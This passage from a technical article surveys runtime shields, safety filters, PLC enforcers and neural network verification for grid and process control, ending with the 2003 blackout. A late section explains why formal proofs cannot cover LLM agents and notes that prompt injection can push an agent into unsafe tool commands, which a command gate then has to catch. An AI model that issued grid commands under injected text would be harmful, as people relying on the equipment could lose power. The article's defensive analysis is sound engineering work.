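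A small region makes the decision module switch too early. On the three-bus grid, a fallback controller that can only adjust generators cannot keep the grid safe at a demand of 110 MW with line 1–3 open, so the decision module would have to refuse the repair whenever demand might rise that far. A fallback controller that can also shed load has a larger region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the region by computing it separately for different operating conditions and switching among several fallback controllers. The researchers used this method to supervise a neural network steering a small robot. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

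### Shields built from rules about time

Some constraints concern the order and timing of commands, such as a rule that a valve must stay shut for a few seconds after closing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to automatically generate a shield from such rules. They designed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward.

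Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and customers draw 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

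G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

The formula on the second line means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A matching formula sets the same rule for opening.

A program then combines the rules with a rough model of the tank and treats the result as a game. In each round, the environment chooses any change in level that the model permits, and the shield chooses a valve setting. The program starts with all positions that break no rule, removes those from which the environment can force a violation, and repeats until there are no more to remove. The remaining positions are the model's recoverable set. The game for this tank has 602 positions, and the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve could add 2 litres per second for three seconds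 while nobody draws water, raising the level from 93 to 99.

The shield can come before the learned controller and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after it and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The second arrangement also works for a controller that has already been trained. The controller can submit several ranked actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

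Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the tank never breaks a rule, and that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour the model permits would then lead to a violation. The proof covers sequences of any length, but it holds only while the real tank behaves as the model permits. If the inflow ever reached 3 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold. In the game, the program counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield, because it can't plan for behaviour the model excludes.

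The method also needs a model with a manageable number of positions. A grid with only 20 branches has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of open and closed lines, not counting the possible levels of demand.

### Predictive safety filters: find a way back each time

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute a large recoverable set in advance. It searches for an escape plan whenever the controller proposes a command. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter takes the proposed command u_L and looks for N commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that

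minimize |u₀ − u_L|

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every state and command within its limits, and x_N ∈ T

T is the terminal set, a small set of states for which engineers already have a controller that keeps the system safe indefinitely. If some plan begins with u_L, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the command closest to u_L that begins a plan. If the filter later finds no new plan of full length, it follows the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to T.

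On the three-bus grid, T could be the states with every line in service and moderate demand. Suppose the repair takes three hours. If the forecast shows demand passing 100 MW in four hours, the plan "open the line, wait, close it after three hours" works, and the filter approves the command. If the forecast shows demand passing 100 MW in two hours, no such plan exists, and the line stays closed. The approval in the first case would be a mistake if demand actually passed 100 MW before the repair was finished.

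To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for each later step of the plan. They reduce the limit at step i by the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

where ρ describes how quickly a controller can correct a deviation from the plan. They prove that, for any chosen ε, there is some model error small enough that the process stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. The proof also assumes that a plan exists at the start and that a controller can steer the process back towards its plan after small deviations.

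The test used a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright, to 180°, without passing 185°. It succeeded after eight attempts and 30 seconds of practice with no violations, whereas the same learning method broke the limits without the filter. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits at the twentieth and last step of each plan are 38% tighter than the real ones. The theorem is proved, but the values used to apply it to this pendulum came from random simulations.

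Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching all possible plans. It rejects some commands that a full search would allow, because another plan might work where the backup controller fails.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even small deviations from the model can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second calculation that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This calculation steers the process back to states where the original filter works. A gate designed this way could approve a command that reduces an overload without eliminating it, while *TwinGridShield*'s rule would block that command.

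### Control barrier functions: slow down near the limit

A control barrier function measures how far the process is from the edge of a set it must not leave, and the accompanying rule limits how fast that distance may shrink. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, presents this as a counterpart to the older theory of stability, with applications that include a robot walking on stepping stones. In a simple form, the rule is

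h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state), with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose a tank has a limit of 10 m and a current level of 8 m, so the distance to the limit, h, is 2 m. With γ = 0.25, h may shrink by at most 25% per step, so it must still be at least 1.5 m after the next command. If an agent requests a rise of 0.9 m, the filter cuts it to 0.5 m, the nearest value the rule allows, and the level rises to 8.5 m. If the level keeps rising as fast as the rule allows, the next two rises are 0.375 m and about 0.28 m. After k steps, h is at least 2 × 0.75ᵏ m, which is always positive, so the tank never overflows.

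A gate that checked only the next level would have allowed the full 0.9 m twice, taking the tank to 9.8 m. That is harmless if the inflow can stop at once. But suppose the valve closes slowly, so the rise in each step is at least the previous rise minus 0.3 m. A tank at 9.2 m that has just risen by 0.9 m will rise by at least 0.6 m and then 0.3 m, reaching at least 10.1 m. Overflow is therefore already unavoidable at 9.2 m, even though that level is within the limit.

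The slow valve can also make the barrier rule impossible to satisfy. If the water is at 8 m and has just risen by 0.9 m, the rule requires the next rise to be at most 0.5 m, but the valve can only reduce it to 0.6 m, even though the water could still stop safely at 8.9 m. The distance to the limit is therefore not a valid barrier function for this tank. A valid one also subtracts how much the water will rise while the valve closes, which gives 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 m. Closing the valve as fast as possible keeps this value constant, so there is always a command that satisfies the rule.

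The proof depends on finding such a function, which Jäger and colleagues call an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. They also warn that near the edge of the set, small fluctuations can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment. Once engineers have a valid function, checking a command takes little computation because it requires only one step of prediction. The rule works best for commands that the filter can scale down. A breaker is either open or closed, so the filter can only accept a switching command, refuse it or substitute another.

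### Two grid shields from 2026

Two recent studies put a shield between a learned controller and a simulated power grid. One of them, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), trained a neural network to choose between doing nothing and disconnecting any one line. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. In the hierarchical version, the network proposes general goals for the grid's layout, and a separate layer carries them out.

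Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The table shows averages. Malik forced a line out of service in the tests on the 14-bus grid.

| Grid | Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Plain | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| 14-bus | Plain, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| 14-bus | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
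| Larger | Plain | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger | Plain, with shield | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Larger | Hierarchical | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Larger | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield helped the plain controller on the small grid, but lines still reached 114% of their limit on average. A likely reason is that the shield never tests the command it substitutes. After a line has failed, doing nothing can leave another line overloaded. The best controller on the small grid needed the shield only once in four runs, so most of that controller's advantage must come from something other than the shield. On the larger grid, which the controllers had not seen in training, the plain controller survived every step without a shield, so that test provides little evidence about the shield's value.

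The design does not prove Malik's claim that safety is an invariant that holds regardless of the learned controller. That would require a proof that a safe action is always available, and the shield simulates only one step ahead. Some versions are labeled "CBF", for control barrier function, but the paper defines no barrier function and describes these versions as a veto on unsafe actions. Malik names longer simulations as future work.

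Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, looks further ahead, though only by one second. The controller performs automatic generation control, which keeps frequency and the exchange of power between regions on target. It is a Decision Transformer, a neural network of the type used in LLMs, trained on 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller running the grid. It receives the last 3.2 seconds of data and a target score, and predicts the adjustments to 48 generators that would achieve that score. Shamseldein tested it on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America, modified to replace 14 large generators with wind turbines.

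Each proposal must pass two checks. An algebraic screen takes about 2 milliseconds and estimates the new line flows as

new flows ≈ measured flows + H · (changes in generation)

where H is a table of how much each line's flow changes per megawatt produced at each bus. The screen also checks voltages and limits how far generators may move in one step. A second check then simulates the frequency with the swing equation, which describes how spinning generators speed up or slow down when supply and demand differ:

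(2H_sys / f₀) · dΔf/dt = ΔPₘ − ΔPₑ − D · Δf

Δf is the deviation from the normal frequency f₀. ΔPₘ is the change in the mechanical power driving the generators, and ΔPₑ is the change in the electrical power drawn from them, both as fractions of total capacity. D is damping, which reduces the imbalance as the frequency moves. H_sys is the system's inertia in seconds, and a grid with less inertia changes frequency faster. With this study's value of H_sys = 3.1 seconds, a sudden 5% shortfall makes the frequency of a 60 Hz grid fall at 60 × 0.05 / (2 × 3.1) = 0.48 Hz per second. With the original grid's 5.2 seconds, it falls at 0.29 Hz per second.

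The check simulates one second and rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. When it rejects a proposal, a conventional controller takes over for that step. This happened 0.78% of the time in the main tests.

This second check isn't a proof either. The 5% shortfall would pass it, since the frequency falls at less than 0.5 Hz per second and is still at 59.52 Hz when the simulation ends. Without damping or help from other generators, the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz about a quarter of a second later. The simulation also treats all the generators as one machine, so it can't detect generators in one region swinging against those in another. Shamseldein acknowledges this gap. It matters because one analysis found that the conventional controller more than doubled the damping of such a swing,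 but found no added damping from the Decision Transformer.

The tests provide little evidence about frequency safety, because the simulator itself balanced supply and demand at every step. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with either controller. Shamseldein also compared the screen's estimates with AC power flow in 200 random cases and recommends setting the margin ε from the previous section to 10.24 MW. This figure comes from a sample, so it doesn't rule out larger errors.

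The fallback worked as intended when the learned controller faced unfamiliar conditions. On the original grid, which had higher inertia, the checks rejected 99.9% of its proposals, so the conventional controller issued nearly all the commands. The design resembles Simplex but lacks a proof that the conventional controller can handle any state the grid is in when it takes over.

### Enforcement next to the equipment

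Engineers can also place a check at the bottom of the control hierarchy, beside the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that operate pumps and valves. A PLC is a small industrial computer that repeats a scan cycle: it reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to the equipment. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put a separate device, the enforcer, between each PLC and everything it communicates with. They designed it to contain malware, but it works the same way on bad commands from an AI agent higher in the hierarchy.

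An engineer writes down which sequences of sensor readings, messages and commands are correct, and an algorithm turns this description into an enforcer. The enforcer can allow each action of the PLC, suppress it, or insert another action before it. Suppose that after a high level reading, the PLC must close the inlet valve before the scan cycle ends. If the PLC sends "open", the enforcer suppresses the command. If the PLC is then about to end the cycle without having sent "close", the enforcer inserts "close" first. A gate that only approves or rejects commands couldn't add the missing "close".

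Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcer leaves correct behaviour unchanged, prevents incorrect sequences, and never halts the PLC or traps it in an endless loop of suppressed actions. They prove the same for networks of PLCs. The proofs cover a PLC under an attacker's full control, provided that the scan cycle still finishes on time. The researchers assume that the sensor readings reaching the enforcer are genuine, and that the enforcer is a physically separate device that has no internet or USB access and cannot be reprogrammed while it runs. They also connected real enforcers and PLCs to a simulated water treatment plant and infected the PLCs with five kinds of malware.

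The enforcer contains no model of the water. It guarantees that "close" follows a high reading, but whether the valve then shuts in time depends on the level the engineer set as "high". With the slow valve from the tank example and a rise of 0.9 m per step, the tank would overflow at a threshold of 9.2 m, even though the enforcer had worked as proved.

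## Can a learned controller be proved safe before it is switched on?

Shields and enforcers check commands while the process is running. Engineers can also try to prove beforehand that the learned controller never produces an unsafe output, which could reveal a fault before the controller touches any equipment. Such a proof has to follow the arithmetic of the controller's neural network, which has several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear step.

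### The worst case over a whole region

A proof of this kind needs a region of inputs and a limit. For a network that sets generators, the region X might contain every case in which the demand at each bus lies between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The limit might be the rating of one line. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, and c is the flow that results from it, the verifier has to find

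ν* = max over all x in X of max(0, c(f(x)) − c_max)

ν* is the worst violation the network can cause anywhere in the region X. If ν* = 0, the network does not violate the limit for any input in X.

Testing can only give a lower bound on ν*, the true worst-case violation, while verification gives an upper bound. If the worst violation in a million tests is 0.05 and the verifier's bound is 0.35, ν* lies between those two values.

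The nonlinear step makes this hard. Most networks that researchers verify use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If z is positive for every input in the region, or negative for every input, the unit is linear there and adds no difficulty. If z can have either sign, the unit is undecided.

A network with one input and two such units is enough to show the problem. For x between 0 and 1, its output is

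y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose y must not exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range of values forward through the network. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. A bound of 2 neither proves that y stays within the limit nor shows that y can exceed it. The bound is too high because the method treats the units as independent, when in fact the first outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = 0.

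Splitting the region at x = 0.5 removes the problem. In the lower half, the first unit always outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1. In the upper half, the roles are reversed, so again y ≤ 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and interval bounds can prove the limit of 1.5 only after the split.

### Exact answers and fast bounds

An exact method hands the whole question to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets a variable b that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, its output a must satisfy

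a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

These constraints force a = z when b = 1 and a = 0 when b = 0. The solver searches for the values of x and all the b's that maximize the violation. In the example, it would return a maximum violation of exactly 1 and an input that produces it.

Verification can be slow because n undecided units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver has to examine nearly all of them. The network is linear within each pattern, so each one is easy to check, but twenty units give about a million patterns and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Usually the solver can discard most of them in groups. In the example, a single split settles both units, since they can't both be on.

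No known method avoids this growth for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks that each encode a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables. A network's output reaches 1 for a permitted input only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

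CROWN, a family of methods that has become the standard for larger networks, gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

CROWN works backward from the output through the layers, replacing each unit with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. Finding the maximum of that function over a box of inputs takes almost no computation.

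In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units. The upper lines are x for the first unit and 1 − x for the second, and they add up to 1, so CROWN proves the limit of 1.5 without any split. It succeeds where interval bounds fail because it accounts for both units' dependence on the same x.

The choice of α can also decide whether a proof succeeds. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function x − ReLU(2x − 1) rises to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Its upper bound is x − α(2x − 1), which reaches 1 if α is 0 or 1 but stays at 0.5 if α is 0.5. A version called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. In networks with many layers, even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. β-CROWN then splits undecided units into their on and off cases, and GenBaB does the same for other nonlinear functions, such as the products of voltages in the AC power flow equations.

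*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes how the tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods in stages. The tool first searches for an input that breaks the limit. If it finds none, it computes one quick bound, and if that is inconclusive, it starts splitting the problem into pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

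The tutorial's usual procedure for control problems splits the input ranges instead of the network's units, which suits systems with few variables. A grid with 503 loads, each with a real and a reactive demand, gives the network 1,006 inputs, and halving every range once would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁶ pieces.

### Networks that set generators

The most ambitious attempt at such a proof for power grids concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within all the grid's limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to approximate the solutions for grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units. The 793-bus grid appears to be the largest AC power-system case with formal worst-case bounds as of late 2026.

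Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives all the flows and generator outputs. A "power network" predicts only the generator settings, and a conventional power flow solver computes the rest. The solver works by repeated approximation, so CROWN can't carry bounds through it. They could therefore bound every constraint for the voltage network, but only those on the generators' real power and voltage for the power network.

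The main idea was to use CROWN during training as well as afterwards. Ordinary training penalizes violations in the examples the network sees. The new method also penalizes CROWN's upper bound on the violation over the whole range of demand, from 60% to 100% of nominal. The penalty covers voltages and line flows first and generators later, because tighter bounds on voltage also tighten the bounds on power.

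α,β-CROWN can only answer whether the violation stays below a given number, so the researchers found the final bounds by binary search. If the tool proved that a violation couldn't exceed 8, for instance, the search would try 4 next. If the tool found a counterexample or ran out of time, the search tried a higher number. Searches stopped after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

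The table shows the results for the voltage network with ordinary training (before the arrow) and with the new training (after it). The figures are in per unit (pu), which means multiples of a reference value. One pu of voltage is the normal voltage, and one pu of power is usually 100 MW.

| Grid | Generators' real power | Generators' reactive power | Line flow | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
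| 118-bus | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

The only zero in the table is for line flow on the 57-bus grid, the one case in which the voltage network provably never breaks the limit. Giraud and colleagues call all the constraints "verified", but for the rest this means that the size of the violation has a proven ceiling. At 793 buses, the ceilings allow a generator to exceed its limit by up to 466 MW and a voltage to fall outside its allowed band by up to 0.35 pu, which would be 140 kV on a 400 kV grid. The researchers write that the voltage bound might need to fall further before widespread use.

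The new training made the network easier to analyse, but the results don't show whether it also reduced the true worst voltage violation, let alone 150-fold. In 5,000 tests on the 793-bus grid, the worst violation was 0.01 pu with ordinary training and 0.05 pu with the new training. Together with the proven upper bounds, these tests put the true worst case between 0.01 and 53 pu with ordinary training, and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu with the new training.

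Some of the remaining gap comes from the time limits and some from the approximations in the bounds. When the researchers verified the power networks over narrower ranges of demand, nearly all the bounds fell to almost zero. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed high even over very small ranges, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear equations that turn voltages into power and flow.

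Giraud and colleagues argue that the large generator violations matter less because an operator can hold each generator at its limit. This fixes the violation at that generator, but it also changes total production. Other generators then have to make up the difference, and the flows and voltages are no longer the ones the proof covered.

A more basic difficulty is that the voltage network's predictions imply a certain demand at every bus, which may differ from the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the implied total was within about 3% of the actual total, but bus by bus the network matched only 84.9% of active demand and 72.0% of reactive demand on average. With ordinary training, it matched 89.5% and 81.7%. The grid has to serve the actual demand, so its voltages and flows will differ from the predicted ones, and the bounds apply only to the predictions.

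The power network avoids this problem because the solver balances supply and demand exactly, but this design has no available bound on line flow. On the 300-bus grid, the worst line violation found in tests of this design rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu after the new training, which penalized only generator violations.

The advantage of these networks is speed. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver, and its generation costs were within about 1% of the solver's. Training took 28 hours with the new method and 20 without it.

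### What the verification contest adds

VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verifiers, includes a benchmark on the same problem. Its networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, two for each of 201 loads, about as many loads as a 300-bus grid has. The AC equations are built into the networks as extra layers because the contest's format for writing limits can't express sines and cosines. The verifier has to show that any violations of the power balance, line flow, generator output and voltage constraints stay within a tolerance.

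The region is much smaller than the one in Giraud and colleagues' study. It consists of small changes around one pattern of demand that has a valid solution. The designers chose its size so that a simple search wouldn't find a violation. Four of the seven tools in the 2025 contest were entered in this benchmark. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so it can't prove that no violation exists.

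The contest also checks whether the verifiers' results are correct. In the main set of benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first, with 2,575 cases solved and no recorded errors. NeuralSAT came second, with five results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. CORA had two such results and SobolBox had 55. When the organizers also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking a limit, the totals rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 437 for SobolBox.

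They allowed this tolerance because the same network, given the same input, had produced slightly different outputs on different hardware. An engineer relying on a proof therefore needs a small margin, and ideally evidence that a second program can check. Kaulen and colleagues call such checkable proofs a long-term goal for the contest.

### From one output to a running loop

All the proofs described so far are open-loop, meaning they cover the network's output for one input. But a controller acts repeatedly, and each command changes the measurements used to choose the next one. The process can therefore become unstable even if every command is within its limits.

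A controller that has been proved never to command more power than a generator can produce may still push the grid's frequency out of its standard range. Suppose it overcorrects, so that each correction reverses the frequency deviation and makes it 1.5 times as large. A deviation of 0.02 Hz becomes −0.03, then 0.045, then −0.0675 Hz, which is outside the standard range of ±0.05 Hz.

Closed-loop reachability analysis includes the process in the calculation. The program starts from a set of possible states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the process and controller together can reach in one step, and repeats from that new set. If none of these sets overlaps with the unsafe states, the controller is safe for that number of steps. Each computed set is a little too large, however, and the error carries into the next step.

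*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools that use this method on 12 closed-loop problems, including a quadrotor, a car and a docking spacecraft. None was a power grid, none had more than 12 state variables, and the time horizons ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds. CORA, one of the tools, took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of the 12-variable quadrotor's flight. It failed on the spacecraft problem because the computed set kept growing, although the simulated flights looked stable.

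The training method also has a large effect on verification time. For a small robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Maiti and Dey (2024) made the closest attempt on power grids, in *Smart Grid Security*. They trained a neural network to disconnect loads and reduce generation in order to defend simulated 14-, 37- and 39-bus grids against attacks. Their verifier took 20 minutes to compute the range of outputs the network could produce for measured frequencies of up to 80 Hz. It then checked whether that range overlapped the unsafe states, which they defined as frequencies outside 58 to 62 Hz.

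But the network's outputs are breaker signals and generator settings. The verifier would need a model of the grid to work out what frequency they would cause, and the published algorithm doesn't include one. The researchers also tested the network in a closed loop with a real-time grid simulator, where it kept the frequency safe under several kinds of attack, but the proof covers only the network on its own.

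With a Lyapunov function, one can prove stability for all future time by looking only one step ahead. The function assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the process must approach the target. For a controller that reverses each frequency deviation and halves it, V can be the size of the deviation. For the controller that makes deviations 1.5 times as large, this V grows at every step, so the proof fails.

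For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. Li and colleagues give the condition that a verifier then has to check for every x in a box B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

Here κ is the fraction by which V must fall, and ρ sets the size of the certified region. If the condition holds, a process that starts among the states in B with V(x) < ρ stays among them and approaches the target. If that region also lies inside the safe set, the learned controller could act as the fallback in a Simplex design. Almost the same procedure can check a control barrier function.

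So far, proving a learned controller safe before it is switched on works only for small systems. One family of problems in VNN-COMP 2025 concerns learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and another concerns a simplified quadrotor with six. A dynamic model of a 140-bus grid can have 700 state variables.

Most closed-loop proofs also assume that the controller sees the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) removes this assumption by letting the state estimate differ from the true state by up to a fixed bound. A network verifier finds every command the controller could give within that bound, and the analysis assumes the worst of them. The proof holds as long as the real error stays within the bound. The examples were a taxiing aircraft and a rover, both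 with few enough variables for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

### What a change to the grid or the network does to a proof

A proof covers one set of weights, one range of inputs and one model of the grid. If demand at a single bus reaches 101% of nominal, Giraud and colleagues' bounds no longer apply. Operators would most want a guarantee on the hottest or coldest day of the year, when demand is most likely to fall outside the range the proof covers.

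Opening a line changes the equations that turn voltages into flows, so it also invalidates the bounds. To cover the N-1 rule on a grid with 1,000 elements, engineers would have to verify the neural network for 1,000 altered grids as well as the intact one. At 300 seconds per search, a single constraint would take about 83 hours of computing. A neural network trained only on the intact grid might well fail. The calculations can run in parallel, but taking several lines out at once for maintenance multiplies the number of cases.

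The same problem affects neural Lyapunov functions. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) point out in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* that earlier ones could adapt to changed parameters but became invalid after any change in topology. They instead train one small network for each type of component, such as a kind of bus or line, and combine copies to match the grid in use. If the grid loses a line, they remove one copy and don't need to retrain. The final check can use either a solver or a large set of samples, but samples alone provide strong evidence rather than a proof.

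Retraining also invalidates a proof, because even a small change in the weights produces a different function. A controller that keeps learning during operation remains proved safe only if every update is verified before it takes effect. Retraining doesn't invalidate a shield's guarantee, which doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions.

Verification before use is therefore most practical for a small network with a narrow task that seldom changes, such as controlling the voltage of one solar plant or the level in one tank. It can also find faults that testing has missed, which makes it useful even when a full proof is not feasible.

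### Why these proofs don't extend to LLM agents

Size is the most obvious obstacle. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 is devoted to verifying transformers, the basic design behind LLMs. Its two networks had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while LLMs have billions. The designers had shrunk the networks and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. Faster computers and better bounds may narrow the gap in size, but they wouldn't solve the other two problems.

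A proof has to cover a defined region of inputs. For a neural network that controls generators, that region might be "every demand between 60% and 100%", a box defined by two numbers for each input. Text prompts don't form a box like this. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces each, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

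The contest's language benchmark shows what researchers can do now. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and ask whether a tiny classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. A successful proof covers every point in the box, although many of these points may not correspond to any sentence. The proof does not cover the model that produced the numbers, or any rewording that falls outside the box.

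The other problem is stating the property to prove. "This setpoint never exceeds 100 MW" can be written as a short formula about a number, but no comparably short formula separates safe texts from unsafe ones. Whether "open line B" is a safe answer depends on the present flow, and the same words do nothing if they are part of a report on yesterday's work.

Engineers could restrict the property to the structured commands the agent sends to its tools. The property would then require that, for every text the agent might read and every state of the grid, the command leads to a state in the safe set. This is precise, given a model of the grid, but it covers every text an attacker could write. Prompt injection works on current language models, so the property is probably false for them, in which case a perfect verifier would return a counterexample instead of a proof.

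The part of this statement that engineers can check is the command itself, which a gate can test whatever text led to it.

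## What happens when the check's picture of the grid is wrong?

A gate can follow its rule and still approve a harmful command if its data are wrong. In the three-bus grid, a gate that tests only the flows right after a command approves opening line 1–3, because line 2–3 would then carry 90 MW and its recorded limit is 100 MW. If that record is out of date and the true limit is 80 MW, the gate still approves the command, and line 2–3 is loaded 12.5% over its true limit. If a relay then disconnects line 2–3, the customers at bus 3 lose power.

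*TwinGridShield* tests such errors. Rafy left the gate's model of the 14-bus grid unchanged and judged 1,000 commands against a second version, treated as the true grid. In some runs, the true demand at each bus differed from the gate's figure by a random amount, up to a set percentage. In others, the true rating of every branch was lower than the gate's figure by that percentage. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate approved.

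| Size of the error | Demand wrong | Ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors did more harm because they were all in the same direction. Demand errors partly cancel out. If one bus draws more than the gate assumes and its neighbour draws less, the flow on the line that feeds both may hardly change. The gate refused no safe commands in any of these runs. Recorded ratings that are too high can't cause the gate to refuse a safe command, because any flow above the recorded limit is also above the lower true one.

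### The grid model on the day of the 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout began in Ohio and spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), found errors in both line ratings and data on the state of the grid. FirstEnergy, the utility where the blackout began, had assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated the summer emergency ratings of many of its lines. Wind cools a line, which lets the line carry more current. In parts of the Akron area that afternoon, the wind was no more than 0.6 metres per second.

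The more serious error was at MISO, the organization that oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's area. Its computer model showed lines in service that were not:

- 12:15: MISO's state estimator produced a result that disagreed badly with the measurements. One line was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have told the estimator so.
- 13:00: An analyst corrected the line's status by hand and got a good result. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the estimator's automatic runs, and now forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch.
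- 14:02: Stuart–Atlanta, a 345-kilovolt line in a neighbouring area, touched a tree and tripped. The estimator had no automatic link to this line either.
- 14:40: Staff noticed that the automatic runs had stopped and restarted them, but the estimator couldn't find a solution.
- 15:09: An engineer suspected Stuart–Atlanta. The operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service, and the engineer kept trying with the wrong model for another 20 minutes.
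- 15:29: The operator telephoned the neighbouring coordinator, which confirmed that the line was out.
- 16:04: The estimator and the failure analysis were back in automatic operation, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

The loss of Stuart–Atlanta mattered because it disabled the estimator, though it had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's grid. After FirstEnergy lost the first of three major lines at 15:05, its grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and MISO had no working analysis to detect this with.

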